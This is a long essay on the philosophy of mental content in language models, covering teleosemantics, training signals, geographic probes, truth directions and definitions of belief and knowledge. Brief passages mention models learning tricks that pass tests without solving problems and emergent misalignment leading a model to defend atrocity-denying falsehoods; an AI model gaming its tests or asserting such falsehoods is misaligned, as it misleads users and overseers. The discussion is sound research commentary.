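Some commenters on the dialogue reply that failed predictions are what reveal an error. If so, whether the Great Wall misconception shows up as an error depends on which predictions count. A model that only predicts the next words does well with the misconception. A model that uses the same state to describe what an astronaut's photograph would show makes a false prediction, but a text-only model never receives the photograph. One commenter tentatively suggests that even human beliefs are only about how past observations bear on future ones, and never directly about the world. If so, all the content in a system that observes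 only text would be about text.

A model's other stored facts may offer a better test. The Great Wall's width, the Moon's distance and the sharpness of human sight together imply that nobody on the Moon could see the wall. If a model has stored these facts and drops its answer that the wall is visible when it combines them, it is treating the state as one about the wall. If the state were only about what people believe, there would be no conflict, because people can believe the wall is visible even if it isn't.

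Some apparent errors come from the measurement. Another commenter points out that a unit researchers have extracted as a cat detector may respond to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector doesn't. If the network's own detector does respond to raccoons, later layers may correct the error.

### Error as malfunction

Wentworth and Petersen look for the missing standard in teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what the state is for. A heart is for pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it, which is why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls such norms descriptive. Saying that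 a heart is supposed to pump blood reports something about its history without implying that it has a duty.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history of selection as well as a causal link because they treat misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction. A state has the function of carrying some information if selection or learning preserved the state because it carried that information in the past.

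If learning preserved a "horse" state because it responded to horses, then the state misrepresents a cow as a horse when a cow triggers it at night. A state can even be wrong most of the time. An animal's alarm state may respond to a hundred harmless noises for every predator and still be about predators, because fleeing from a harmless noise does the animal much less harm than failing to flee from a predator.

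The theory's main defenders disagree about details that matter for language models. Consider a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. For Ruth Millikan, the content of the frog's visual state depends on what must be present for the frog's response to succeed as it did in the past. That is food, so a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it. For Karen Neander, the content depends on what natural selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving, as the pellet is. For Nicholas Shea, content depends on which outcomes some process has stabilised, and on what information or structure explains the system's success in reaching them. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's own survival.

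For a text-only model, an approach like Neander's has the distance problem and tends to imply that the model's states represent text. On Millikan's and Shea's approaches, a state's content depends more on what made the state useful, which could be something further away than the text.

One commenter on the dialogue doubts that selection history can exclude cows from the state's content. If none of the animal's ancestors ever met a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the state malfunctions if responding to this cow will be selected against later. A language model faces no future selection unless developers train it again.

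Another commenter asks whether training puts any pressure on the individual parts of a network. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each part responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, provided the mixtures combined in the right way. This is a fair warning, but the parts could still have functions, because training adjusts every weight according to its effect on the result, much as natural selection preserved hearts through their effect on whole animals. Those functions may be strange. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have "alien" contents, which don't match human concepts because the models' training was so unlike human learning.

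### A duplicate with no history

The best-known objection to teleosemantics is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and seems to remember them. It seems odd to deny that he has any thoughts, but, as Landau and Keren explain, he lacks the history of natural selection and learning that classical teleosemantics relies on to determine content.

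The equivalent for a language model is a random number generator that happens to produce exactly the same weights as a trained model. If asked for the capital of Australia, both models would compute the same activations and answer "Canberra". Every probe and every intervention would also give the same result in both. According to teleosemantics, however, only the trained model could represent the fact, and researchers with only the two weight files couldn't tell which model that was.

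On Shea's version, functions can come from learning and survival as well as from evolution, so Swampman could acquire contents as he learned from what he did. The random model could also acquire them if developers trained it further. But neither would represent anything at the moment it was created.

Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this. An accidental arrangement of pebbles that spells "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has no content of its own either, and the random model differs mainly in being more complicated. The objection is strongest for people who think that whatever explains a system's behaviour now must also determine its content. It doesn't help us decide whether the content of real language models is text, opinion or the world, because they all have a history of training and the dispute is about what that training selected for.

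### What pretraining selects for

Williams concludes that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations, because it rewards only predicting the next token correctly. It doesn't penalise the most likely continuation for being false. The misconception about the Great Wall therefore receives the same reinforcement as a truth that appears equally often, and a model that repeats it has succeeded at its task.

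Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, arguing that any beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens, because its training consists entirely of token prediction. Floridi and colleagues similarly hold that a model learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", which is a pattern in human language about the world and not a pattern in the world. They say a model works in a "quoted environment", where it can relate one sentence to another but can't compare a sentence with how things are.

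Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that models can't represent the world because nobody trained them to. A process can produce abilities that it doesn't directly reward. Natural selection, for example, rewards offspring, not true beliefs, but an animal that can tell where the food is tends to have more offspring. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it may serve by doing so. They argue that pretraining alone can produce functions directed at the world.

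1. People can describe any one situation in an enormous number of ways.
2. A model can predict these descriptions by memorising them, or by tracking the hidden factor that lies behind them all.
3. Tracking the factor takes far fewer weights. Minimising the prediction loss is also mathematically equivalent to compressing the text, and the best compression follows the structure that produced it.
4. Training therefore favours states that track hidden factors.

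They think this works in at least some limited domains, and use Othello-GPT as an example.

For stored facts, the argument leaves open what the hidden factor is. Writers write what they believe, so a fact affects their text mainly through their beliefs. If t is the text, b the writer's belief and p the fact, then roughly:

P(t | b, p) = P(t | b)

Once a model represents what people believe, representing the fact as well doesn't improve its predictions. This makes no difference in Othello, because the players' moves fit the real board. It matters for the Great Wall, because a state that tracks the popular belief compresses most of the text about the wall, while a state that tracks the truth doesn't. So when opinion and fact differ, the compression argument gives reason to expect a model to represent the opinion, even if the model has had no feedback from people.

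A model might still represent the world because doing so is more efficient. Most widely shared beliefs about simple matters are true, so a model might store the facts once and add adjustments for writers who get them wrong. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. A model built this way would have states about the world, but it would also need a separate state for the common mistake about the Great Wall. The content could therefore differ from one stored fact to another.

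Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can set the model a task about the world, and the model then favours activations that suit the task. This selection lasts only as long as the prompt, so it can't give a function to a fact stored in the weights.

### What human raters select for

Williams thinks, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, that post-training on people's ratings changes what a model's states are for. When raters prefer an answer because it is true, its truth helps explain why the model now tends to give it. If this view is right, a model trained on ratings that repeats the misconception about the wall is wrong by its own standard.

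Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with judges who rank pairs of answers only by how truthful they are. One common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to reduce:

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )

Here a is the answer the judges preferred and b the one they rejected. The model now gives these answers the probabilities p(a) and p(b), and before this stage it gave them p₀(a) and p₀(b). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as a becomes more probable and b less so. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states survive this process because they carry information about the world that leads to true answers. Even a model that often invents things can have states about the world, if training preserved those states because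 they tracked it.

However, the formula contains nothing about the wall. The fact can affect the formula only by affecting which answer the judges count as a. If the judges share the misconception, a is the false answer.

This supports the position of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It argues that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It also argues that activation vectors and features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs that people express in text and ratings. On this view, the model's state about the wall is accurate both before and after fine-tuning.

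Suppose that the judges rate answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five. Training then reinforces the true answer 95 times and the popular falsehood five times. The hypothesis that the states are for tracking truth explains 95 of these cases, whereas the hypothesis that they are for tracking the judges' beliefs explains all 100. By contrast, a pellet doesn't feed a frog no matter who mistakes it for a fly, so the frog's mistakes were never rewarded as the five falsehoods were.

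Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, draws a similar contrast between animals and language models. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which natural selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. A language model's training selects for adequate language instead, and Cojocariu argues that the model's connection with the world derives from that of the human raters.

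There are two good replies to this. First, developers choose raters and rating procedures partly because they want true answers, and they would replace raters who turned out to be badly informed. So developers select for truth at a higher level, even though each update follows a rater's opinion. Second, the pupil who learned about Canberra at school was taught in a similar way. The teacher marked "Canberra" correct because the teacher believed it, and would also have marked a mistake correct if the teacher shared it. If this made the model's state about opinion, it would make the pupil's memory about opinion too, which almost nobody accepts.

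One possible reason to treat the pupil and the model differently is the rest of the pupil's mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish basic representations, such as the brain's states for visual edges, from complex ones, which get part of their content from basic ones. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are complex because they come from other people's reports, but they are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière classify a model's states about uranium as complex too. But the pupil also has basic representations, shaped by evolution and direct experience, while a text-only model may have none about anything beyond text. All its content about the world would then depend on people's basic representations. The dispute is mainly about whether a system that depends on people in this way can have original content, and the selection history of its answers doesn't settle that.

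A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post raises the opposite worry, that their conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves successfully, and people judge its success too. A teleosemanticist can accept that the controller has very simple contents, as one might for the thermostat, but then representing the world is less of an achievement than it sounds.

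The conference paper argues that a system's states need not be directed at the world for the system to have abilities that matter in the world, at least where understanding is concerned. If this is right, a model whose states are not directed at the world may lose less than one would expect. A model that represented what well-informed people believe would give the same answers as one that represented the facts, except where well-informed people are wrong.

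In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a whole language model as the same kind of thing as a scientific model. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate text that its makers constructed, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. This could explain why a company's chatbot is supposed to correct the misconception about the wall even if most writers repeat it. But such content is derived, because it depends on the makers' purposes, and Ruyant's view is compatible with any answer about the model's internal states.

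### Answers that a program checks

Developers also train models on tasks where a program checks the answer, so whether an attempt passes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The program may run the model's code against tests, or compare the model's answer with the known result of a mathematical problem. Training makes the successful attempts more probable.

This kind of training directly affects some stored facts. Many programmers expect round(2.5) to give 3 in Python, but current versions give 2, because they round halves to the nearest even number. A model that has stored the common belief will write code that fails any test in which the difference matters, however many web pages repeat the belief. Training therefore rewards the model for storing what Python does, rather than what programmers believe or what is most common in text. If the state that survives this training has any content,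 there is a strong case that it is about Python itself.

The case is weaker for capitals and the Great Wall. A program can check "Canberra" only against an answer key that somebody wrote. If that person believed that Sydney was the capital, training would reinforce "Sydney". Automatic checking of such facts is much faster than human rating, but the model still learns about the world through someone's beliefs. Even in programming, training rewards only passing the tests, so a model can also learn tricks that pass them without solving the problem.

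Robots offer a clearer case. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models that learn from images, language and a robot's own movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot achieve a result, such as moving an object. A robot that misjudges where a cup is will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone has written about the cup. Connecting an already trained language model to a robot would not have this effect, because the robot's successes would not have shaped the model's states.

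### Maps of places and dates

Theories based on structure offer another way to choose between the three contents. A street map represents a town partly because its lines are arranged in the same way as the streets. If a model's states for cities are arranged in the same way as the cities, this might be a reason to think the states represent the world rather than text.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found such an arrangement in the Llama 2 models. They ran the models on the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. They then scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training:

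R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes scored about 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection to relying on structure in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Take 200 capitals and the relation "is north of", and any 200 states of a model. Pair each state v with a capital f(v) in any way at all. Then define a new relation between states:

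v is "above" w exactly when f(v) is north of f(w)

The states, related by "above", now have exactly the same structure as the capitals, related by "north of". The same could be done with 200 pebbles. If any relation counts, the claim that a model shares the structure of the world means only that the model has enough states.

The objection is much weaker when researchers fix the relation in advance, for example as position along a line in activation space. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with linear probes, which also worked on places they had not been trained on, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation of their maps.

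However, the statistics of text also match a map rather well, so anything that shares the map's structure shares theirs too. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word vectors, which give each word a single list of numbers based on the words that occur near it and involve no further computation. These vectors reproduced much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result on the same places and people. Static vectors for Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between different things with the same name, did as well as Pythia 2.8B on the locations of places and as well as Llama 2 7B on years of death. Language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a large margin. Where the study could examine this advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, rather than from ordering them correctly within each. Words for a country's language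 and institutions would be enough to put a place in the right country.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how such maps can come out of word counts. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls off smoothly as the gap grows. In a 12 × 12 table of these counts, the strongest pattern, apart from the overall average, is a pair of waves that gives month number k the coordinates:

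(cos 30k°, sin 30k°)

These points lie on a circle in calendar order. A model that compresses the table will keep this pattern, so it will arrange the months in a circle even with no other information about the year. By the same reasoning, historical dates fall along a curve and places fall on a curved sheet. Weaker waves with shorter periods add detail, which helps linear probes read off exact positions. The paper proves this for simple word-vector models and finds that the predictions also hold for a range of larger models.

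These results show that a model could learn its map from text statistics, but not that the map is about text statistics. A person who had never travelled could sketch a rough map of Europe by noticing which cities people mention together, and it would still be a map of Europe. The results do remove one argument that the model's map is about the world, because we would expect the map to resemble the world whether it was about the world or about text.

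### Which structure the model uses

Williams accepts that resemblance is too common to fix content, and adds that the system must use it. This requirement has two parts.

The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Brain cells might differ slightly in colour, and one could match their colours with something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. The resemblance must also help to explain the system's success. The distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids don't affect how well the frog catches flies. Some cells in a rat's brain provide a positive example. Each is most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain finds a short path by passing activity through this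 network while the rat is standing still.

As evidence of sensitivity in language models, Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. This suggests that the model sometimes uses a consistent relation between countries and capitals, but it doesn't show whether the relation stands for being the capital or for a pattern in how people use the words.

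Yida Chen and colleagues found evidence about success in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude, then moved a city's activation away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activation closer to the true coordinates helped only slightly. The models were therefore using something that resembles a map. But Chen's team didn't test whether disturbing the activation's resemblance to word statistics instead would have hurt performance even more.

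Williams proposes an experiment to make this comparison. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of a model's states, once to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and once to match how often the names occur together. These two patterns differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names often occur with Sydney and Lagos, which are not their capitals. Whichever adjustment improved the model's performance more would show which resemblance the model relies on.

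Interpreting the result, however, requires knowing what counts as good performance. Williams thinks a model with only pretraining performs well when it gives high probability to likely tokens, and a model trained on human feedback performs well when it gives true answers. Chen's team measured truth in models that had only pretraining, which is the wrong measure by Williams's standard. So structure can show which relations a model uses, but it can't settle by itself whether the content is text, opinion or the world. The standard of success has to come from the model's training, which reopens the dispute about raters and their beliefs.

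### Frequency and truth

Models prefer words that often occur together, but most of the errors this causes don't show whether models represent text, opinion or the world. Kang and Choi found that the bias behind the GPT-J errors described earlier persisted in larger models and after further training on facts. Writers almost always follow "The capital of Illinois is" with "Springfield", so when GPT-2 prefers "Chicago", it is wrong about the text as well as about public opinion and Illinois. It is right only that "Chicago" and "Illinois" often occur together. Such errors are good evidence that a model has no reliable state for capitals, but they don't show that its more reliable states are about text.

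Misconceptions are more informative, because a good prediction of text about them can be false. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a mistaken belief. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. The score may exaggerate the problem, since Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. It is harder to dismiss their finding that larger models, which predict text better, were generally less truthful.

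We would expect this if pretraining preserves whatever helps a model continue what people write. It counts against the view that pretrained models simply answer from states about the world, but a model could have such states and still repeat the mistake. Like the model in Williams's example of the bad geographer, it might store the fact and also predict that the writer has got it wrong. Its answer would be the same whether it had stored only the misconception or the truth as well.

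## Representing, believing and knowing a fact

A language model can represent that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without taking Holmes to be a real person. The representation has content, and it would be wrong if the stories put Holmes in Oxford Street, but it doesn't commit the model to any claim about who has lived in London. A model may also represent a claim in order to reject it. To answer "no" to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", it has to process the claim that Sydney is the capital.

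Representing, believing and knowing a fact are therefore three different things. Let p be the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

- A model *represents* that p if it has an internal state with that content.
- It *believes* that p if it also takes p to be true, which means treating p as correct when it works out what to write.
- It *knows* that p only if p is true and the belief came about in the right way.

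A pupil who learned from a misprint can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody can know it, because it is false. Belief in this sense doesn't require consciousness or a feeling of conviction.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose which one will earn them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read all of its activations, change them, and restart from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output.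 They propose four standards, each of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy:* the tag is mostly right about things the model should have learned. To test this, researchers read it on settled facts, such as which cities are capitals.
- *Coherence:* the tag respects logic and ignores wording. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should get opposite tags, while "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one. The tag should also work for combinations of sentences joined by "and".
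- *Uniformity:* one way of reading the tag works for every subject. A probe trained on the locations of cities should also work on the sizes of numbers. If "true" and "false" swap directions between the two subjects, the tag fails.
- *Use:* the tag guides what the model writes. Researchers can test this by changing the tag and checking whether the output changes to match.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, although beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They compare the problem to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can look for mistakes later.

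Accuracy alone can't identify a model's beliefs. Researchers can measure it only on settled questions, where the truth nearly always coincides with what most Westerners believe and with what is easy to verify online. They can test coherence on unsettled questions as well. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that tags both "even" and "odd" as true is incoherent. However, the opinions of most Westerners are fairly coherent, so a tag for those opinions could pass this test too.

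### The search for a marker of truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction in activation space using coherence alone, without correct answers as labels.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No".
2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
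3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement's activation, and do the same for "No", so that the two words no longer separate the statements.
4. Train a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both probabilities near 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the total loss is 0.01.

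The loss is also 0.01 if they are 0.1 and 0.9. So the method can sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever labelling made it more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose the labelling without any answers.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards "Yes" or "No", were right 67.2 percent of the time. An ordinary probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 percent. In one test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

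The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, even though the result looks like a model marking one answer as true and giving another. Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions affected models in much the same way. Most of the datasets also concerned a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive, so the results provide little evidence about facts stored in the weights.

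Negation caused trouble for both kinds of probe. The probes that did badly on negated sentences in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment used a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose labelled training statements never contained a "not". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* reports that training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search was also fragile. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) suggests that this is because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, the word "Yes" or "No". The probe then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be truth.

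Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that would pass such tests. Their "mass-mean" probe subtracts the average activation for false statements, μ_F, from the average for true ones, μ_T. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they conclude from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models represent truth along a line.

Later experiments support this for simple facts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, a linear probe on Llama 3 8B distinguished true statements from altered ones with over 95 percent accuracy in the middle and last layers. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the activations in one layer tended to make the right answer more probable, even after several false sentences. These results are evidence of both accuracy and use, though the intervention was tested only on facts about which languages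 people speak.

Uniformity is harder to achieve. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to statements formatted as chat messages. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time in a late layer of Llama 3.3 70B, but did no better than chance in some middle layers.

### Why training might produce such a marker

Pretraining rewards predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a model would mark sentences as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes as an explanation that falsehoods tend to occur together. In a collection of human-labeled news articles, 2.09 percent of the clearly true or false event mentions were false. If falsehoods were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09 percent.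 A model that detects one falsehood in a text can therefore predict the rest of the text slightly better.

The study tested the idea on a very small model and artificial data. Each training example named a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading saves this many bits on the last prediction:

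H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.99, the saving is only about 0.08 bits, but this was enough for a linear separation between true and false examples to appear. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the separation appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 steps.

The separation arose because the model retrieved the attribute it had stored for the first subject and compared it with the attribute in the text. Matching attributes partly cancelled out and left a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which made the model's next prediction more confident after a match than after a mismatch. Llama 3 8B was similarly sensitive to context. Putting two false sentences before a factual prompt, instead of two true ones, made the right answer about 4.6 times less probable.

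In this artificial world, the "true" attribute is just the one that training most often paired with the subject. This does not by itself favour the rival reading of truth probes, that they detect what people commonly assert, because a marker of belief would have to work in much the same way. A model without a search tool can compare a new sentence only with what it has stored. If it has stored the misconception that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a marker of belief and a marker of common assertion would both tag that claim as true. To tell the two markers apart, researchers need claims that the model has stored both as widespread and as wrong.

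The artificial data also suggest a different explanation of what a probe detects. The reliability of the whole example, rather than the truth of one sentence, helps the model predict the last attribute. A probe might therefore detect that the writer is trustworthy, or that the current speaker would make the claim.

### Playing a part

Role-play can test whether probes detect what the speaker would say. When a model plays Charles Darwin, Darwin is the speaker. Darwin would have agreed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, which is false. A probe that detects what the speaker would say should classify this claim as true while the model is in character.

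Sturgeon and colleagues found that intensive character training moved the readings only about an eighth of the way towards "true". They also tried lighter methods, using ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. On their scale, the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After further training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98.4 percent of the time. Scores for false claims the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true claims the character would have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the model defended the false claims 14 percent of the time and the true ones 65 percent. It often took back a false claim while staying in character.

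The researchers also trained a probe to separate false claims the character would have accepted from false claims the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to represent what the character would say separately from whatever the truth probe detects, which is good evidence against the speaker reading. But the result doesn't show that the truth probe detects belief. The false claims must have scored about 0.38 before the training, far above the average falsehood, so the truth probe may respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that it may track coherence or likelihood.

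Other training changed the probe's readings much more. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. In a Llama model trained this way, the probe's reading rose by 0.28 on false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. The model defended false claims 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time. A few models can thus come to assert similar falsehoods through quite different internal changes, which someone who reads only the answers could miss.

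However, the probe is a poor predictor of whether a model will defend a particular statement. Among the role-playing models, the rate of defending a claim rose with the probe score, from about 7 percent for claims one standard deviation below the average to 27 percent for those one standard deviation above it. The models still abandoned most high-scoring claims when challenged.

### Beliefs and decisions

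Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define beliefs by how they guide the output and don't require them to be accurate. They asked models factual questions, such as which city is France's capital, but first gave them a false answer, such as New York, and credited it to a source like the BBC. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe something, and counted how often "Paris" or "New York" appeared in the description. The false answer showed up more strongly when the original prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post.

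They then amplified the activations for the answer the model had not chosen. Across two models and two kinds of task, this moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. Any movement in that direction counted as a success, even if the answer stayed the same. The experiment shows that the model uses these states, but it doesn't establish that they are beliefs. A detective can keep thinking about a suspect without believing that the suspect is guilty, and a model could have an active state for New York because it is rejecting the claim.

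Beliefs should also make different kinds of behaviour consistent with each other. Someone who thinks rain is 80 percent likely should give a high number when asked, take an umbrella and accept a good bet on rain. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models for this consistency on three problems: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases per problem. In three of the prompts, they asked the model how likely the claim was. In the other 13, they asked it for decisions, including bets and choices with stated penalties for each kind of error.

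They assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used:

log[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = a + b log[z / (1 − z)]

The numbers a and b are fixed for each type of decision, and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a stronger belief to act when the same decision took the form of a bet.

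This is strong evidence that a single degree of belief usefully describes both what capable models say and what they do about a claim. But Block's imaginary look-up table could pass the same test, so anyone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of internal state will want more evidence. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open.

Their test also supplied the evidence about each patient or player in the prompt, so it didn't test stored facts. In two models they examined more closely, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had happened to write first, so these beliefs depend partly on the particular conversation. A belief that Canberra is the capital should be much more stable if it comes from the weights, and the same 16 kinds of prompt could test whether it is.

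Models are worse at reporting why they made a choice. The word "superficial" in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that having a belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and not on inner workings. Freedman and Toni asked fairly small models to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. But when the language models named the quality that mattered most to a choice, it matched the one that best explained the choice in the statistical model only 61.0 percent of the time. Where the two differed, removing the quality identified by the statistical model changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, while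 removing the one the language model named changed it in 36.0 percent.

Freedman and Toni conclude that these models have only a weak form of superficial belief. But their evidence is about priorities. A model with a poor idea of why it prefers one drug over another could still have a firm belief about Australia's capital.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Even if a model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, it may not know it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five philosophical definitions of knowledge and worked out what each would require of a language model. They then surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

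| Knowledge is | What a model needs | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and has a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training document that states it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
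| Basic, with no definition in terms of belief | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that predicts well | The claim is true, and believing it leads to mostly correct beliefs about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

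Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the definition used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but that mammals don't lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the first definition. It meets the second because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also meets the last, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

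Fierro and colleagues' version of the first definition is too strict, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and many people who know that a platypus is a mammal would also say that mammals don't lay eggs. The third definition is hard to apply, because nobody has found a separate store of knowledge in a language model. If the store is taken to be whatever the model outputs, the definition counts every false statement in that output as knowledge.

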